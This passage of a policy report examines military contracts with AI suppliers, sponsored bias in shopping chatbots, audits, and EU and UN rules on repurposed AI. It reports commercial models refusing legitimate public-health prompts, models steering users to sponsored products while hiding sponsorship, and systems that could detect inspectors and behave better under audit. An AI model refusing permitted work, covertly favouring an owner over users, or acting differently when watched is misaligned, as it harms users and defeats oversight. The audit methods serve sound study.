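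The democratic argument works well against a supplier that wants to approve operations one at a time, but it is much weaker against a limit that both sides accept before delivery. Makers of other equipment also state what it is fit for, and a customer who disagrees can buy something else. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch. The reliability argument for the weapons exclusion holds only until tests show that the model is good enough, when Anthropic would have to reconsider. The surveillance exclusion is a judgement about what the law ought to be, and Hegseth says a company should not make that kind of judgement for the country.

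Elected lawmakers do not fully control what "all lawful uses" permits. Some of the relevant limits are the Pentagon's own policies, which the Secretary can rewrite without a vote in Congress. Others depend on how government lawyers read a statute in a secret case that no court may ever see. A supplier that accepts the phrase is therefore trusting the customer to interpret the limits on its own conduct.

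### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. In *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), OpenAI claims the deal has more safeguards than any earlier one for classified use, including Anthropic's. The deal has the same two exclusions as Anthropic's and a third, on high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. OpenAI quotes the contract's wording on lawful use, weapons and surveillance, but only describes the other terms. The table includes wording on surveillance added on 2 March.

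| Subject | Published term | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes, consistent with operational requirements and established safety protocols | Who decides what is lawful |
| Autonomous weapons | The model will not independently direct them where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control | Cases where none of these requires it |
| Surveillance | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought commercially | Unintended collection, and everyone who is not American |
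| Deployment | Cloud only, with no models on devices such as drones | Weapons and planning systems that stay connected |
| Safety software | OpenAI runs it, updates it and keeps full discretion over it | What happens if it blocks a use the Pentagon considers lawful |
| Staff | Engineers with security clearances assist, with safety researchers "in the loop" | Whether they can stop a use |
| Termination | OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks it | Who decides that it has |

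OpenAI's weapons clause is much weaker than the exclusion it is meant to express. Anthropic's terms prohibited lethal autonomous warfare outright, while OpenAI's prohibit it only where another rule already requires human control. The clause therefore adds a contractual duty to obey existing rules but no new limit. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* similarly concludes that the whole deal allows any use the government deems legal.

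OpenAI says later changes in law or policy will not loosen the terms, because the contract refers to the rules as they stand today. The published wording only partly supports this. It gives a date for one Pentagon directive, in a sentence about testing autonomous systems before deployment. But the sentence about human control refers to law, regulation and policy without a date, so a government lawyer could argue that it means whatever the policy is at the time. Adding a phrase such as "as in force on the date of signature" would have settled the matter.

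The addition on surveillance is an improvement. It covers data that the government buys from commercial brokers, an area where Anthropic feared the law had fallen behind. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. But the clause forbids only intentional or deliberate surveillance. If an analyst searches a foreign data set that contains many Americans' messages, the Pentagon could say it had not set out to monitor them. The limits both companies negotiated also protect only Americans, so they would not have applied to an operation like Unit 8200's recording of Palestinians' phone calls.

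OpenAI relies most on its technical terms, and on those its deal looks better than Anthropic's. Because the model runs in the cloud with OpenAI's own filters, OpenAI can notice and block forbidden uses, which Anthropic had no means of doing. Cloud-only deployment mainly rules out weapons that must keep working when an enemy jams their radio link. OpenAI goes too far when it argues that this rules out all fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model on the device. A drone with a working link could receive its targets from a model in a data centre.

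Termination is a poor remedy for anything short of a flagrant breach. OpenAI would have to give up the whole contract over one disputed use, and the Pentagon could turn to a competitor. Under the September ruling, a supplier that pulled out over terms the Pentagon found unreasonable would also risk the label Anthropic received. OpenAI told the government that it opposed the label and asked for the same contract terms to be offered to every AI company.

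### Models built for government customers

A contract can limit what a customer may ask a model to do, but the model's response depends on its training. Companies now train separate versions for governments, partly because the commercial ones refuse legitimate work. In 2025, the ordinary version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, a federal public health agency with good reasons to ask about dangerous diseases. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

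The Pentagon has had Claude Gov, Anthropic's family of models for national security users, since March 2025. Anthropic trains these models to follow human values, as it does its commercial models, but has not said publicly which written rules it uses for them. The constitution it published in January 2026 applies only to its mainline, general-access models, and Anthropic acknowledges in it that some specialised models do not fully fit it. The constitution may therefore not show how Claude Gov would respond to a military order.

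This gap matters because trained-in rules can still work where the supplier cannot watch. A model keeps its trained refusals on a classified network, but a usage policy there depends on somebody enforcing it. If the government version refuses less, the limits depend more on the contract. Before accepting a government version, a buyer or overseer should ask for its written rules, or at least a list of how they differ from the public ones, and for the results of tests on that version.

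### The document on "minimal refusal rates"

In September 2026, The Intercept published a document suggesting that the Pentagon wanted refusals kept as rare as possible. The document, which The Intercept obtained through a lawsuit under the US freedom of information law, is an expanded version of OpenAI's 2025 agreement. It lists "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things the company would deliver and defines them as models "designed for national security use cases" that "have minimal refusal rates".

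Whether OpenAI ever agreed to this is disputed. A separate paper, which both sides signed on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI accepted an expanded version with the same number. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing in the release was marked as a draft. A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the publication to disregard that answer, and days later said the document was not the final version. OpenAI says it rejected the wording, which it says the Pentagon proposed, and that the signed contract does not contain it. The Pentagon says the phrase does not appear in any active contract with OpenAI.

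Neither side has given The Intercept the full signed text. In the February agreement for classified networks, the section with the same heading is entirely blacked out. The document is good evidence of what the Pentagon asked for, which OpenAI's own explanation confirms, but weak evidence of what OpenAI delivered. OpenAI also says that it does not supply models with the "guardrails off".

Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI engineer, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means little or no safeguards. She may be right, but the phrase is too vague to tell. A model that refused every request to pick a target would still have a low refusal rate if most requests were to translate weather reports and it accepted all of those. A useful contract would specify two sets of test requests, with a maximum refusal rate for permitted work and a minimum for prohibited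 acts. The customer would get a model that does the permitted work, and an inspector could check whether the maker had removed the limits in the process.

### What the contract should specify

The contract should define prohibited acts in terms that an inspector can apply to a log file. "Mass surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" are too loose, because people who accept these terms may disagree about how they apply in nearly every case. For surveillance, the contract could forbid using the model to search or summarise the messages, movements or purchases of people in the country unless a legal order names each of them. For weapons, it could forbid passing a target from the model to a weapon unless an identified person has reviewed that target and approved the attack. If a definition refers to a law or policy, it should give the version and date. The same prohibitions should bind every contractor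 that resells the model or builds it into a product.

The contract should also name who interprets these definitions. If the customer does, the limit may come to allow whatever its lawyers will approve. If the supplier does, the Pentagon's complaint about a veto is partly justified. A standing arbitrator, such as a retired judge with a security clearance, could rule within days. The parties would still need to agree on what happens until the ruling, which can differ by prohibition. Searches of people's purchase records could stop, since a pause will seldom lead to deaths, but a system that warns of incoming missiles could stay in use because pausing it could be disastrous.

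Enforcement then depends on evidence of a breach. Anthropic's exclusions failed first on this point, because only the party that might commit a breach could detect it. Claude Gov's monitor already scores prompts for risk, so a contract could require the Pentagon to keep those scores, with the prompts and the identity of the unit, and show them to an inspector who works for neither side. The inspector would need a clearance and the right to open files. Microsoft lacked that right when it investigated Unit 8200, because it had promised it away. The inspector could tell the supplier only whether a breach had occurred, so that the supplier learned no military secrets.

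Remedies should escalate, because a supplier whose only option is to end the contract will probably overlook small breaches. The supplier could begin with a formal notice and a deadline, then suspend support for the offending use. A stronger step would be to withhold the next version of the model. The military could keep using the version it had, so operations would not be interrupted, but losing the update would still hurt because models improve within months. If the contract did end, a fixed handover period would ease fears of a sudden shutdown.

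A drafter in the United States also has to allow for the September ruling. Giving enforcement to an independent inspector and arbitrator might help, because the supplier would no longer decide which uses to deny the military. The Pentagon could also acknowledge in the contract that the limits are reasonable, which would make it harder for officials to argue otherwise later. But a court might not allow a contract to restrict powers that Congress gave the Secretary, so neither step is certain to protect the supplier.

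Limits in a licence or contract apply only if the customer signs. When Anthropic insisted on two exclusions, the Pentagon had three other large suppliers, so it faced a migration lasting several months. If all four companies had insisted on the same exclusions, the Pentagon would have had to accept them, build its own model or adapt one that anyone can download.

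## Checking whom a commercial system serves

Unlike a government department buying a model, someone who asks a shop's chatbot which kettle to buy cannot bargain over the terms on which they use it. They usually cannot see what the shop has told the chatbot to recommend, either.

A system repurposed for commercial ends keeps its helpful manner, but its choices favour its owner over its user. It resembles the egoistic robot in the shell game, except that the player could see that robot walk to the winning button. A shopping assistant that favours high-commission products still answers politely and quotes accurate prices, and the products may be decent. Ordinary tests of ability are unlikely to reveal the change. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), telling a model to work adverts into its answers lowered its performance on certain benchmarks by only about 2%.

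Shops are entitled to promote their own goods, and customers expect a salesperson to do so. Users are harmed when they take a commercial system's advice as impartial and end up paying more or buying something that suits them less.

### Assistants with a sponsor

A single sentence of instructions can bias a model's advice. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, had 23 language models advise customers of a flight-booking site that earned commission from certain airlines. The models were encouraged, but not required, to favour those airlines. Each model chose between two flights, and the sponsored one cost almost twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1 and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49%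 of those who seemed poor.

In another test, the customer had already chosen an airline that was not a sponsor. Most models often mentioned the sponsored flight anyway, and on average 65% of those answers did not disclose the sponsorship. The researchers detected no false statements about either flight, so an inspector who checked only facts would have found no problem.

Telling a model to put the customer first does not reliably make it do so. When Wu and colleagues instructed models to act only in the customer's interest, many improved, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini often recommended the sponsored flight more than 90% of the time. A developer who adds such a rule to a model needs to test whether it works on that model.

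In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments on ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI ones. The open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure dropped to 1.0%. This defence is easy to use, but most customers probably won't think of it. In a separate test, the researchers told the models to promote payday lenders, and a user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials.

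These experiments measured what models recommend, but not what people then buy. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people who regularly read e-books choose one from a real catalogue to receive. The researchers had randomly selected a fifth of the books to be "sponsored". Some participants used an ordinary search page, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models. Afterwards, the participants tried to name the books the system had promoted. The last column gives their average accuracy, with a score of zero for anyone who noticed no bias.

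| How the system promoted sponsored books | Readers who chose one | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page ranked them higher | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot tried to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

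Persuasion mattered much more than position on the page. The labels made little difference, and the drop from 61.2% to 55.5% could be due to chance. Hiding the persuasion made it less effective, but the chatbot still sold almost twice as many sponsored books as the search page, and very few readers could tell which books it had promoted.

Customer satisfaction would not have exposed the steering either. Readers could swap their book for a dollar, and those the chatbot had persuaded kept theirs about as often as the others did. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share of persuaded readers who kept theirs fell by only about five percentage points. The stakes were low, though, since a novel sponsored at random may be as good as any other. People might react more strongly if they learned that a chatbot had steered them into an expensive loan.

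In the two flight studies and the book study, researchers wrote the instructions, so the results show what an owner could do with current models but not what any company does.

### Adverts in the major chatbots

OpenAI (2026) began testing adverts in ChatGPT on 9 February 2026, for logged-in American adults on its free plan and its cheap Go plan. By the end of August, adverts were generating revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion from tens of thousands of advertisers, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), published in October, puts ChatGPT's audience at 1.2 billion people a week.

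AI companies say that money does not affect their systems' answers. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) compares their advertising policies. OpenAI says it labels adverts, separates them visually from the answer and doesn't let them influence it. Microsoft puts adverts below Copilot's answer, with a line explaining how they relate to the conversation. Perplexity, an AI search company, says advertisers cannot pay to appear among its related products. Anthropic says Claude will carry no adverts and advertisers will not influence what it writes.

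OpenAI has explained that a language model reads the ChatGPT conversation and picks candidate adverts, which then compete in an auction, as Osmundson (2026) reports in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) adds that a separate system writes the replies, so a fault in the advertising service does not delay them.

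This separation is worth having because the model does not need information about who is paying to write its answers. But it applies only during a conversation. If a company trained its next model partly on which answers brought in revenue, the model could learn to favour advertisers even with no link to the advertising system. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* points out that users without access to the training cannot check for this.

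There is little outside evidence. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries*, by SE Ranking, a company that sells search-marketing tools, reports that the answer did not cite the advertiser as a source in 96% of cases. That fits OpenAI's account, but an answer can recommend a company without citing it, and there is no figure from before the company advertised to compare this with. Academic researchers ran 91 simulated accounts and collected 3,602 adverts. Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* reports that accounts that appeared to belong to people on lower incomes were more likely to receive adverts. This finding is about who sees adverts, not whether the answers change. These findings don't show that OpenAI has broken its promise, and they can't confirm that it has kept it.

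### Rules the operator writes

A company can also bias a system through the rules it enforces. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two open-weight models built to check content against a written policy at run time. The operator supplies the policy and the content, such as a customer's message or a chatbot's answer. The model outputs a verdict on whether the content breaks the policy, along with its reasoning, and the operator decides how to respond.

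When a filter reads a written policy, an operator can correct a bad rule quickly by editing a paragraph, whereas an ordinary filter needs new training examples. OpenAI acknowledges that filters trained on tens of thousands of good examples can still be more accurate, and that reading the policy every time takes more computation.

OpenAI writes, "The developer always decides what policy to use". One of its examples is a review site that screens out reviews likely to be fake. Suppose a retailer owns the site, and its policy also treats any one-star review of the retailer's own brand as suspicious unless the customer attaches a receipt. The model would enforce that clause like any other. It would remove honest complaints about the retailer's kettles posted without receipts, but leave up the same complaints about a rival's.

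The fault is in the policy, so a check of the model's weights would not reveal it, and the model would do well on a test of how accurately it follows policies. A model that follows rules better makes the problem worse. Ready-made policies, such as those for protecting teenagers in OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026), help operators who mean well, but an operator can edit them.

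Because the policy is a text, an auditor can ask to read it. The auditor also needs to know that the system is using that text, which attestation could establish if the fingerprint covered the policy as well as the software. If the policy is long, the auditor would also have to submit matching complaints about different brands and see which ones the system lets through, because a biased clause about receipts may look like a sensible precaution.

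### When the owner has good reason to change the values

An owner who rewrites a model's values may be improving it for its users. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026) describes how Thomson Reuters, which sells legal information and owns a news agency, adapted two open-weight Qwen models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The larger one scored 51.5% on a test of political neutrality, a serious defect in a tool for journalists.

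Working with Imperial College London, the company reset both models to the Public AI Constitution, a set of principles that an open project drafts with public contributions. The team made a small edit to the weights, then trained the models on pairs of answers in which the preferred answer fitted the constitution. Both models gained about 75 points on a 100-point scale for answers about contested geopolitical topics. General ability changed by no more than a point, and the refusal rate for unsafe requests fell by 0.8 percentage points.

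In the same work's adversarial safety tests, however, the larger model's score fell from 95.9% to 78.8% after the reset. The score was back up to 93.4% in the finished product, Thomson, which had much more training. Safety tests are therefore worth repeating after fine-tuning, even if the change is unrelated to safety and one measure of refusals has hardly moved.

Chen and colleagues put the cost of the final training run for the large Thomson model at under $450,000 and that of the whole programme at about $40 million, most of it for research and engineering that the company can reuse. Resetting the values was only one stage of this work. Many large companies and most governments could afford it.

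If a safeguard had let only the original maker change a model's values, a news company would have been left with another company's slant. But the method works with any constitution, and Chen and colleagues encourage other institutions to modify the one they used. A retailer could write a constitution that treats its own brand as usually the sensible choice.

Openness is a better test of legitimacy than whether the owner made a change. Thomson's users can read the constitution and compare the model's answers with it. If an owner resets a model to an unpublished text, users can't make that comparison. A buyer should ask for the new principles, a list of what they replaced, and test results from before and after the change, but someone still has to check what the product does.

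### Volkswagen's two sets of emissions

That check has to take place in ordinary use, because a product can behave well only during an inspection. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software looked for signs of an official emissions test, including the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns on a test rig even though the driven wheels are moving. The software ran the pollution controls fully only when it detected a test, and on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the nitrogen oxides that US rules allowed.

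The laboratory equipment was accurate, but the car's software had a special rule for laboratory tests. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University exposed the problem without reading any of the software. They published measurements from portable equipment carried in cars on public roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit, and a Passat 5 to 20 times. Volkswagen at first blamed technical problems. It admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators had done further tests and threatened not to approve its new models.

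The operator of a chatbot could recognise inspectors too. They tend to use new accounts, tidy questions and the interface meant for software developers, which is easier to automate than the public website. Even without any deception, an audit of the developer interface does not describe the website. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions typed by real people and sent each one to the website and developer versions of ChatGPT and Gemini, less than a second apart. On average, the two versions of ChatGPT shared only 12% of their cited websites, and the two versions of Gemini 15%. The models and search settings behind the two versions may differ for innocent reasons.

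### A paired-query audit

The most direct way to find out whom an assistant serves is to ask it the same questions when its owner has a stake in the answer and when its owner doesn't. For example, a retailer's app might include an assistant for choosing appliances, and the retailer might sell many brands but earn more on its own. An inspector could collect 1,000 different questions from real customers and ask the live app each one twice, from accounts that look like ordinary customers'.

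In the interested run, the assistant works as usual. For the neutral run, the retailer has to remove everything about ownership, commission and sponsors from the assistant's instructions and product data. Both runs use the same stock, prices and reviews, and they alternate in random order so that a change in stock affects both equally.

Suppose the assistant recommends the retailer's brand in 18% of the neutral answers and 24% of the interested ones. The difference is 6 percentage points. Its standard error, which measures how much the difference would typically vary by chance, is

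√(0.18 × 0.82 / 1,000 + 0.24 × 0.76 / 1,000) ≈ 0.018

or about 1.8 points. The difference is more than three times as large. If the owner's interest had no effect, a gap of this size would turn up in only about one audit in a thousand. The true effect probably lies between 2.4 and 9.6 points. The retailer cannot explain it by saying that its kettles are good, because they were equally good in the neutral run.

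This formula treats the two runs as separate samples, which wastes information when both runs use the same questions. The inspector can instead count the questions on which the runs disagree. If the assistant recommended the retailer's brand only in the interested run for 100 questions and only in the neutral run for 40, the difference is still 60 in 1,000, or 6 points, but the standard error falls to about 1.2 points. The inspector can also compare the price and suitability of the two recommendations for each of those 100 questions to see how the bias harmed customers.

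Detecting a small bias takes many more questions. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise from 18% to 20% with the simpler formula, the inspector would need about 6,000 questions in each run. Repeating a few questions many times is not a substitute, because answers to the same question tend to resemble one another. A single pair of answers is not informative either. When Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues repeated a question to ChatGPT, on average only 18% of the products it named appeared in both answers, although some of the mismatch came from different names for the same product.

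The wording of a question may also remove the bias that the audit is meant to measure, as it did when Maier and colleagues asked for a careful comparison table of flights. A person should check a sample of the grades, because in their first attempt the grading model ran out of space before giving a verdict, and the sponsored rate came out at 4.7% when they had expected about 65%.

An outsider cannot remove the owner's commercial interest from a system without the owner's cooperation. One alternative is to record an assistant's answers before and after a company starts advertising, and to compare the change with that for similar companies that do not advertise. Journalists at The Markup audited Amazon by collecting the first and second products from its live search results and working out which features best predicted their order. The best predictor was whether Amazon owned the brand. *Rule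 of Thumb* (2026) repeated the analysis with several statistical models that were about equally accurate. All of them ranked Amazon's ownership first, but their rankings of the other features differed. This is good evidence that ownership and position were correlated. It is weaker evidence of cause than a paired test would give, because Amazon may have used information that the journalists could not see, such as how often customers returned a product.

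### What paired queries miss

A neutral run removes only the interests that someone can switch off. If training has made a model favour certain companies, it may favour them in both runs. In *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026), models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek named their top brand in a category in 70% to 76% of answers on average, with no sponsor involved. *The Invisible Hand* (2025) found that seven models favoured certain suppliers, mostly Google and Amazon, when writing software, and sometimes changed a user's code to include them. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that models linked positive words to their own makers more than to competitors. Such preferences may be accidents of the training text, but they would also hide a deliberate bias. To look for deliberate bias, the inspector could have experts rank the products without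 seeing the brands, and compare their choices with the assistant's.

An assistant can also steer people through the questions it asks. Suppose the retailer's washing machine is very quiet but expensive to run. The assistant asks every customer about noise and never about electricity bills, then honestly recommends the machine that best fits the answers. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) tested this kind of steering in a simulation where the part that made the final recommendation had no information about the sponsor. An inspector who checked each question separately would miss the steering. To detect it, the inspector would need to simulate customers who have a full list of needs but reveal each one only when asked, then score the purchase against the whole list.

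Counting recommendations also misses how hard the assistant sells, which accounted for most of the difference in the book experiment. The simulated customers should also vary in how wealthy they seem and whether they are short of money, because an average can hide a large bias against one such group. *Ads for Agents* (2026) covers adverts that reach an assistant through the tools it consults while shopping for someone. The model then reads the advert's label, but the customer may never see it.

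Finally, the owner has to set up the neutral run, so it knows about the audit and could make the interested run milder too. The inspector should therefore ask some of the questions weeks earlier, without warning, and compare those answers with the interested run. If the retailer's brand came up in 30% of the earlier answers but only 24% of those in the interested run, with no change in stock or prices, the inspector would have good reason to suspect the retailer of reducing the system's bias for the audit, as Volkswagen reduced its cars' emissions during tests.

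## Using law, standards and certification

Vanderelst and Winfield called for legislation after the shell-game experiment. They regard robots as tools and hold that people are always responsible for a robot's behaviour. When they wrote, experts had proposed several sets of principles for robotics, but none had become a binding code.

The European Union has since passed two laws that assign duties to people who alter machines after sale. Lawmakers did not have inversion in mind when they wrote either law, and the most relevant duties did not yet apply in early December 2026.

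### Protecting control software

*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, comes closest to requiring a tamper-resistant ethical layer. It covers most powered machines with moving parts, including robots. It applies from 20 January 2027, a date set by a later correction.

Manufacturers will have to identify the software and data on which a machine's safety depends, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software it is running. It must also collect evidence whenever someone changes its software or configuration, with or without permission, and keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years after each upload. Manufacturers must also prevent operators, and the machine itself as it learns, from changing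 settings or rules in ways that could create a hazard.

Secure boot and a signed log might satisfy these requirements, but the regulation leaves the method to the manufacturer. The regulation covers only software that affects health and safety, so it would apply to an ethical layer that stops a robot from knocking patients over, but probably not to a rule against repeating what patients say in private. The five-year log is meant only to prove to a national authority that the machine complies. The regulation does not give an injured patient's family a right to see it.

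### Who becomes responsible after a change

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, puts its heaviest duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because of its use, such as screening job applicants or identifying people by their faces from a distance, or because it keeps a regulated product safe. The provider, normally the maker, has to manage the system's risks, document how it works and show that it meets the Act's requirements.

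Under Article 25, someone else takes on these duties by substantially modifying a high-risk system, or by changing an ordinary system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. A company that turned a general chatbot into a tool for screening job applicants would become the provider of that tool.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed these duties until 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A type of system already on the market by the deadline can stay on sale without meeting the duties until its design changes significantly. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) explains that one unit lawfully sold before the deadline is enough to exempt the whole type. A company could therefore sell one converted robot in November 2027 and keep selling identical ones for years.

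The amendments also require the original maker to help a new provider, including by supplying technical documentation, information about known failures and access for testing. A maker avoids this duty if it has clearly specified that nobody is to change its system into a high-risk one. The new provider then has to meet the Act's requirements without the maker's help, although the statement does not make the change illegal. The statement is worth including for a maker that wants to discourage repurposing, because it takes almost no effort.

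Most of the AI Act, including Article 25, no longer applies to AI systems that are high-risk only because they are part of a machine. An online guide to the amendments, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped, because the European Commission must add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation by August 2028. But the Commission does not have to carry over Article 25. The Machinery Regulation has its own, narrower test for when someone who alters a machine takes on the manufacturer's duties.

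### Turning a care robot into a guard robot

Suppose a maker sells care homes a wheeled robot with an arm for fetching and carrying, and a warehouse company buys one to patrol at night. (Other rules would apply if the maker sold it as a medical device.) The company's engineer makes the robot faster and rewrites its ethical layer so that protecting stock ranks above protecting strangers.

The company becomes the robot's manufacturer in law if it has made a "substantial modification". This is a change that the original maker did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either protective devices that involve altering the safety control system or measures to keep the machine stable and strong. The extra speed probably meets this test if the robot now needs new sensors to stop it before it hits someone. The company would then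 have to assess the converted robot, document it and declare it safe.

The new ranking is harder to classify. It creates a hazard, since the robot may now hurt a person it would once have avoided, but adding a guard or a sensor does not fix a robot that blocks people on purpose. The company could argue that the only remedy is to restore the old rules, and that it has therefore not made a substantial modification. This argument is even stronger for the shell-game robot, because misleading a player creates no danger that a protective device could reduce. The definition works well for changes such as speeding up a saw, but poorly for inversion.

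| What happens to the robot | Machinery Regulation | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| The company makes it faster and adds sensors to prevent collisions | The company probably becomes the manufacturer | No new duties if the AI is high-risk only as part of a machine |
| The company ranks stock above strangers' safety | Unclear | No new duties from this change alone |
| The company adds face recognition to identify people from a distance | No new duties unless this creates a physical hazard | The company becomes the provider |
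| The company mounts a gun on it | The robot may become a weapon, which the regulation excludes | No new duties from this change alone |
| An army takes it over for purely military use | Unclear, because the exclusion is for machines specially designed for military or police purposes | The Act does not apply |

The answer also depends on who makes the change. A dealer counts as the manufacturer after any modification that might affect the robot's compliance, a much broader test than the warehouse company faces. Private individuals who alter their own robots for their own use are exempt. It is unclear whether this exemption covers someone who alters a robot that looks after their elderly mother.

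A better model for a law on inversion is an unrelated ban in the 2026 amendments, on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a provider breaks this ban, even if it never intended such output, if the output is foreseeable and reproducible "without requiring significant technical modification" and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. Regulators must consider foreseeable attempts to get around the safeguards.

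A similar law could bar makers from selling a robot that a buyer could easily turn against the people it serves, unless the maker had taken reasonable precautions. Lawmakers would have to decide whether adding a minus sign is a significant modification. An inversion test by an outsider could help them decide.

### Export controls on software and weights

Export controls can apply before a foreign army gets hold of a system. Under the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation, exporters need a licence for items on a control list, and sending software abroad electronically counts as exporting it. Riebe, Schmid and Reuter explain in *Creative Uses of IT* that the list leaves out software in the public domain. A general-purpose language model does not obviously match any entry on the list, and even if one did, this exclusion would cover most open-weight models.

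An unlisted item can still need a licence if the exporter knows it is for military use in a country under an arms embargo. But military use here mainly means building the item into military equipment or using it to make such equipment. An army's use of an ordinary language model to summarise intercepted messages might fall outside this definition.

Many countries coordinate their export control lists through the Wassenaar Arrangement, which is not binding and did not yet cover AI when Riebe and colleagues wrote. Exporters may also ignore the rules. Riebe and colleagues report that the Turkish government used the German spyware FinFisher in 2016 and 2017, although Germany had not approved its export.

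In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of the most powerful closed models, defined as those trained with at least 10^26 operations, with exceptions for close allies. The rule did not cover weights that the maker had published. On 13 May, two days before companies had to start complying, the department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, arguing that it would stifle innovation and damage relations with other countries. Other US controls restrict exports to particular countries and listed organisations, and for certain military uses, but they mostly do not cover published software.

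The history of encryption suggests that an export control on model weights would have lost much of its effect anyway. After the Second World War, the United States treated encryption as a military technology and restricted its export. The web then created civilian demand for it, and from 1992 the government repeatedly loosened the limits for mass-market products. Export controls are most useful while only a few suppliers have something that armies want. They don't restrict an army in the maker's own country, or a foreign customer who uses a hosted model without receiving its weights.

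### When an army takes over a civilian system

The AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, "with or without modification". The exemption also covers systems that their makers sold for civilian use. If an army later used the same system for civilian disaster relief, the Act would apply again.

Armed forces must obey the laws of war, whatever software they use. Most countries have joined a 1977 treaty that requires them to check whether any new weapon or method of warfare they adopt is lawful. Each government carries out its own review and does not have to publish it.

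The US military has an internal policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09. OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon cites the January 2023 version, which requires weapons to let people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not specify what level is appropriate. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, though the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive this in an emergency.

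The directive is in some ways stricter about alterations than the civilian laws. The military has to retest a weapon after its software changes, and an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, mission or targets change substantially. Rewriting a robot's ethical ranking would be much easier to classify under this wording than under the Machinery Regulation. But the directive is a Pentagon policy rather than a law, and it covers only weapons.

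Suppose an army in the EU buys the care robot from a local dealer and uses it to guard prisoners. The purchase is not an export, and the AI Act does not apply. The robot carries no weapon, so a policy on autonomous weapons would not cover it. The laws of war protect the prisoners, but they do not require anyone to keep the robot's original rules. The maker may have banned military use in its terms of sale, but it would have to enforce that contract against its customer, which Anthropic found difficult and expensive.

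The Machinery Regulation's requirements for secure software and a log shape the robot's design before the sale, so these protections are still there when the army takes over. Requiring them is probably the most useful thing that civilian law can do about military repurposing. They may not last long against an army's engineers, since Russian developers quickly removed the flight limits on civilian drones.

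### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

A treaty could fill part of this gap. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states and decides by consensus. In October 2026, the designated chair of one of its committees proposed negotiating a protocol by 2028. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) cites a UN vote that month, in which 163 countries backed a resolution, as evidence of broad support for controls.

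Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* counted 98 states in favour at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating such an instrument. The United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover these weapons.

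*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how supporters gave way during the final night. At about 2 a.m., the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By 3:30, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate" and the prohibitions were gone.

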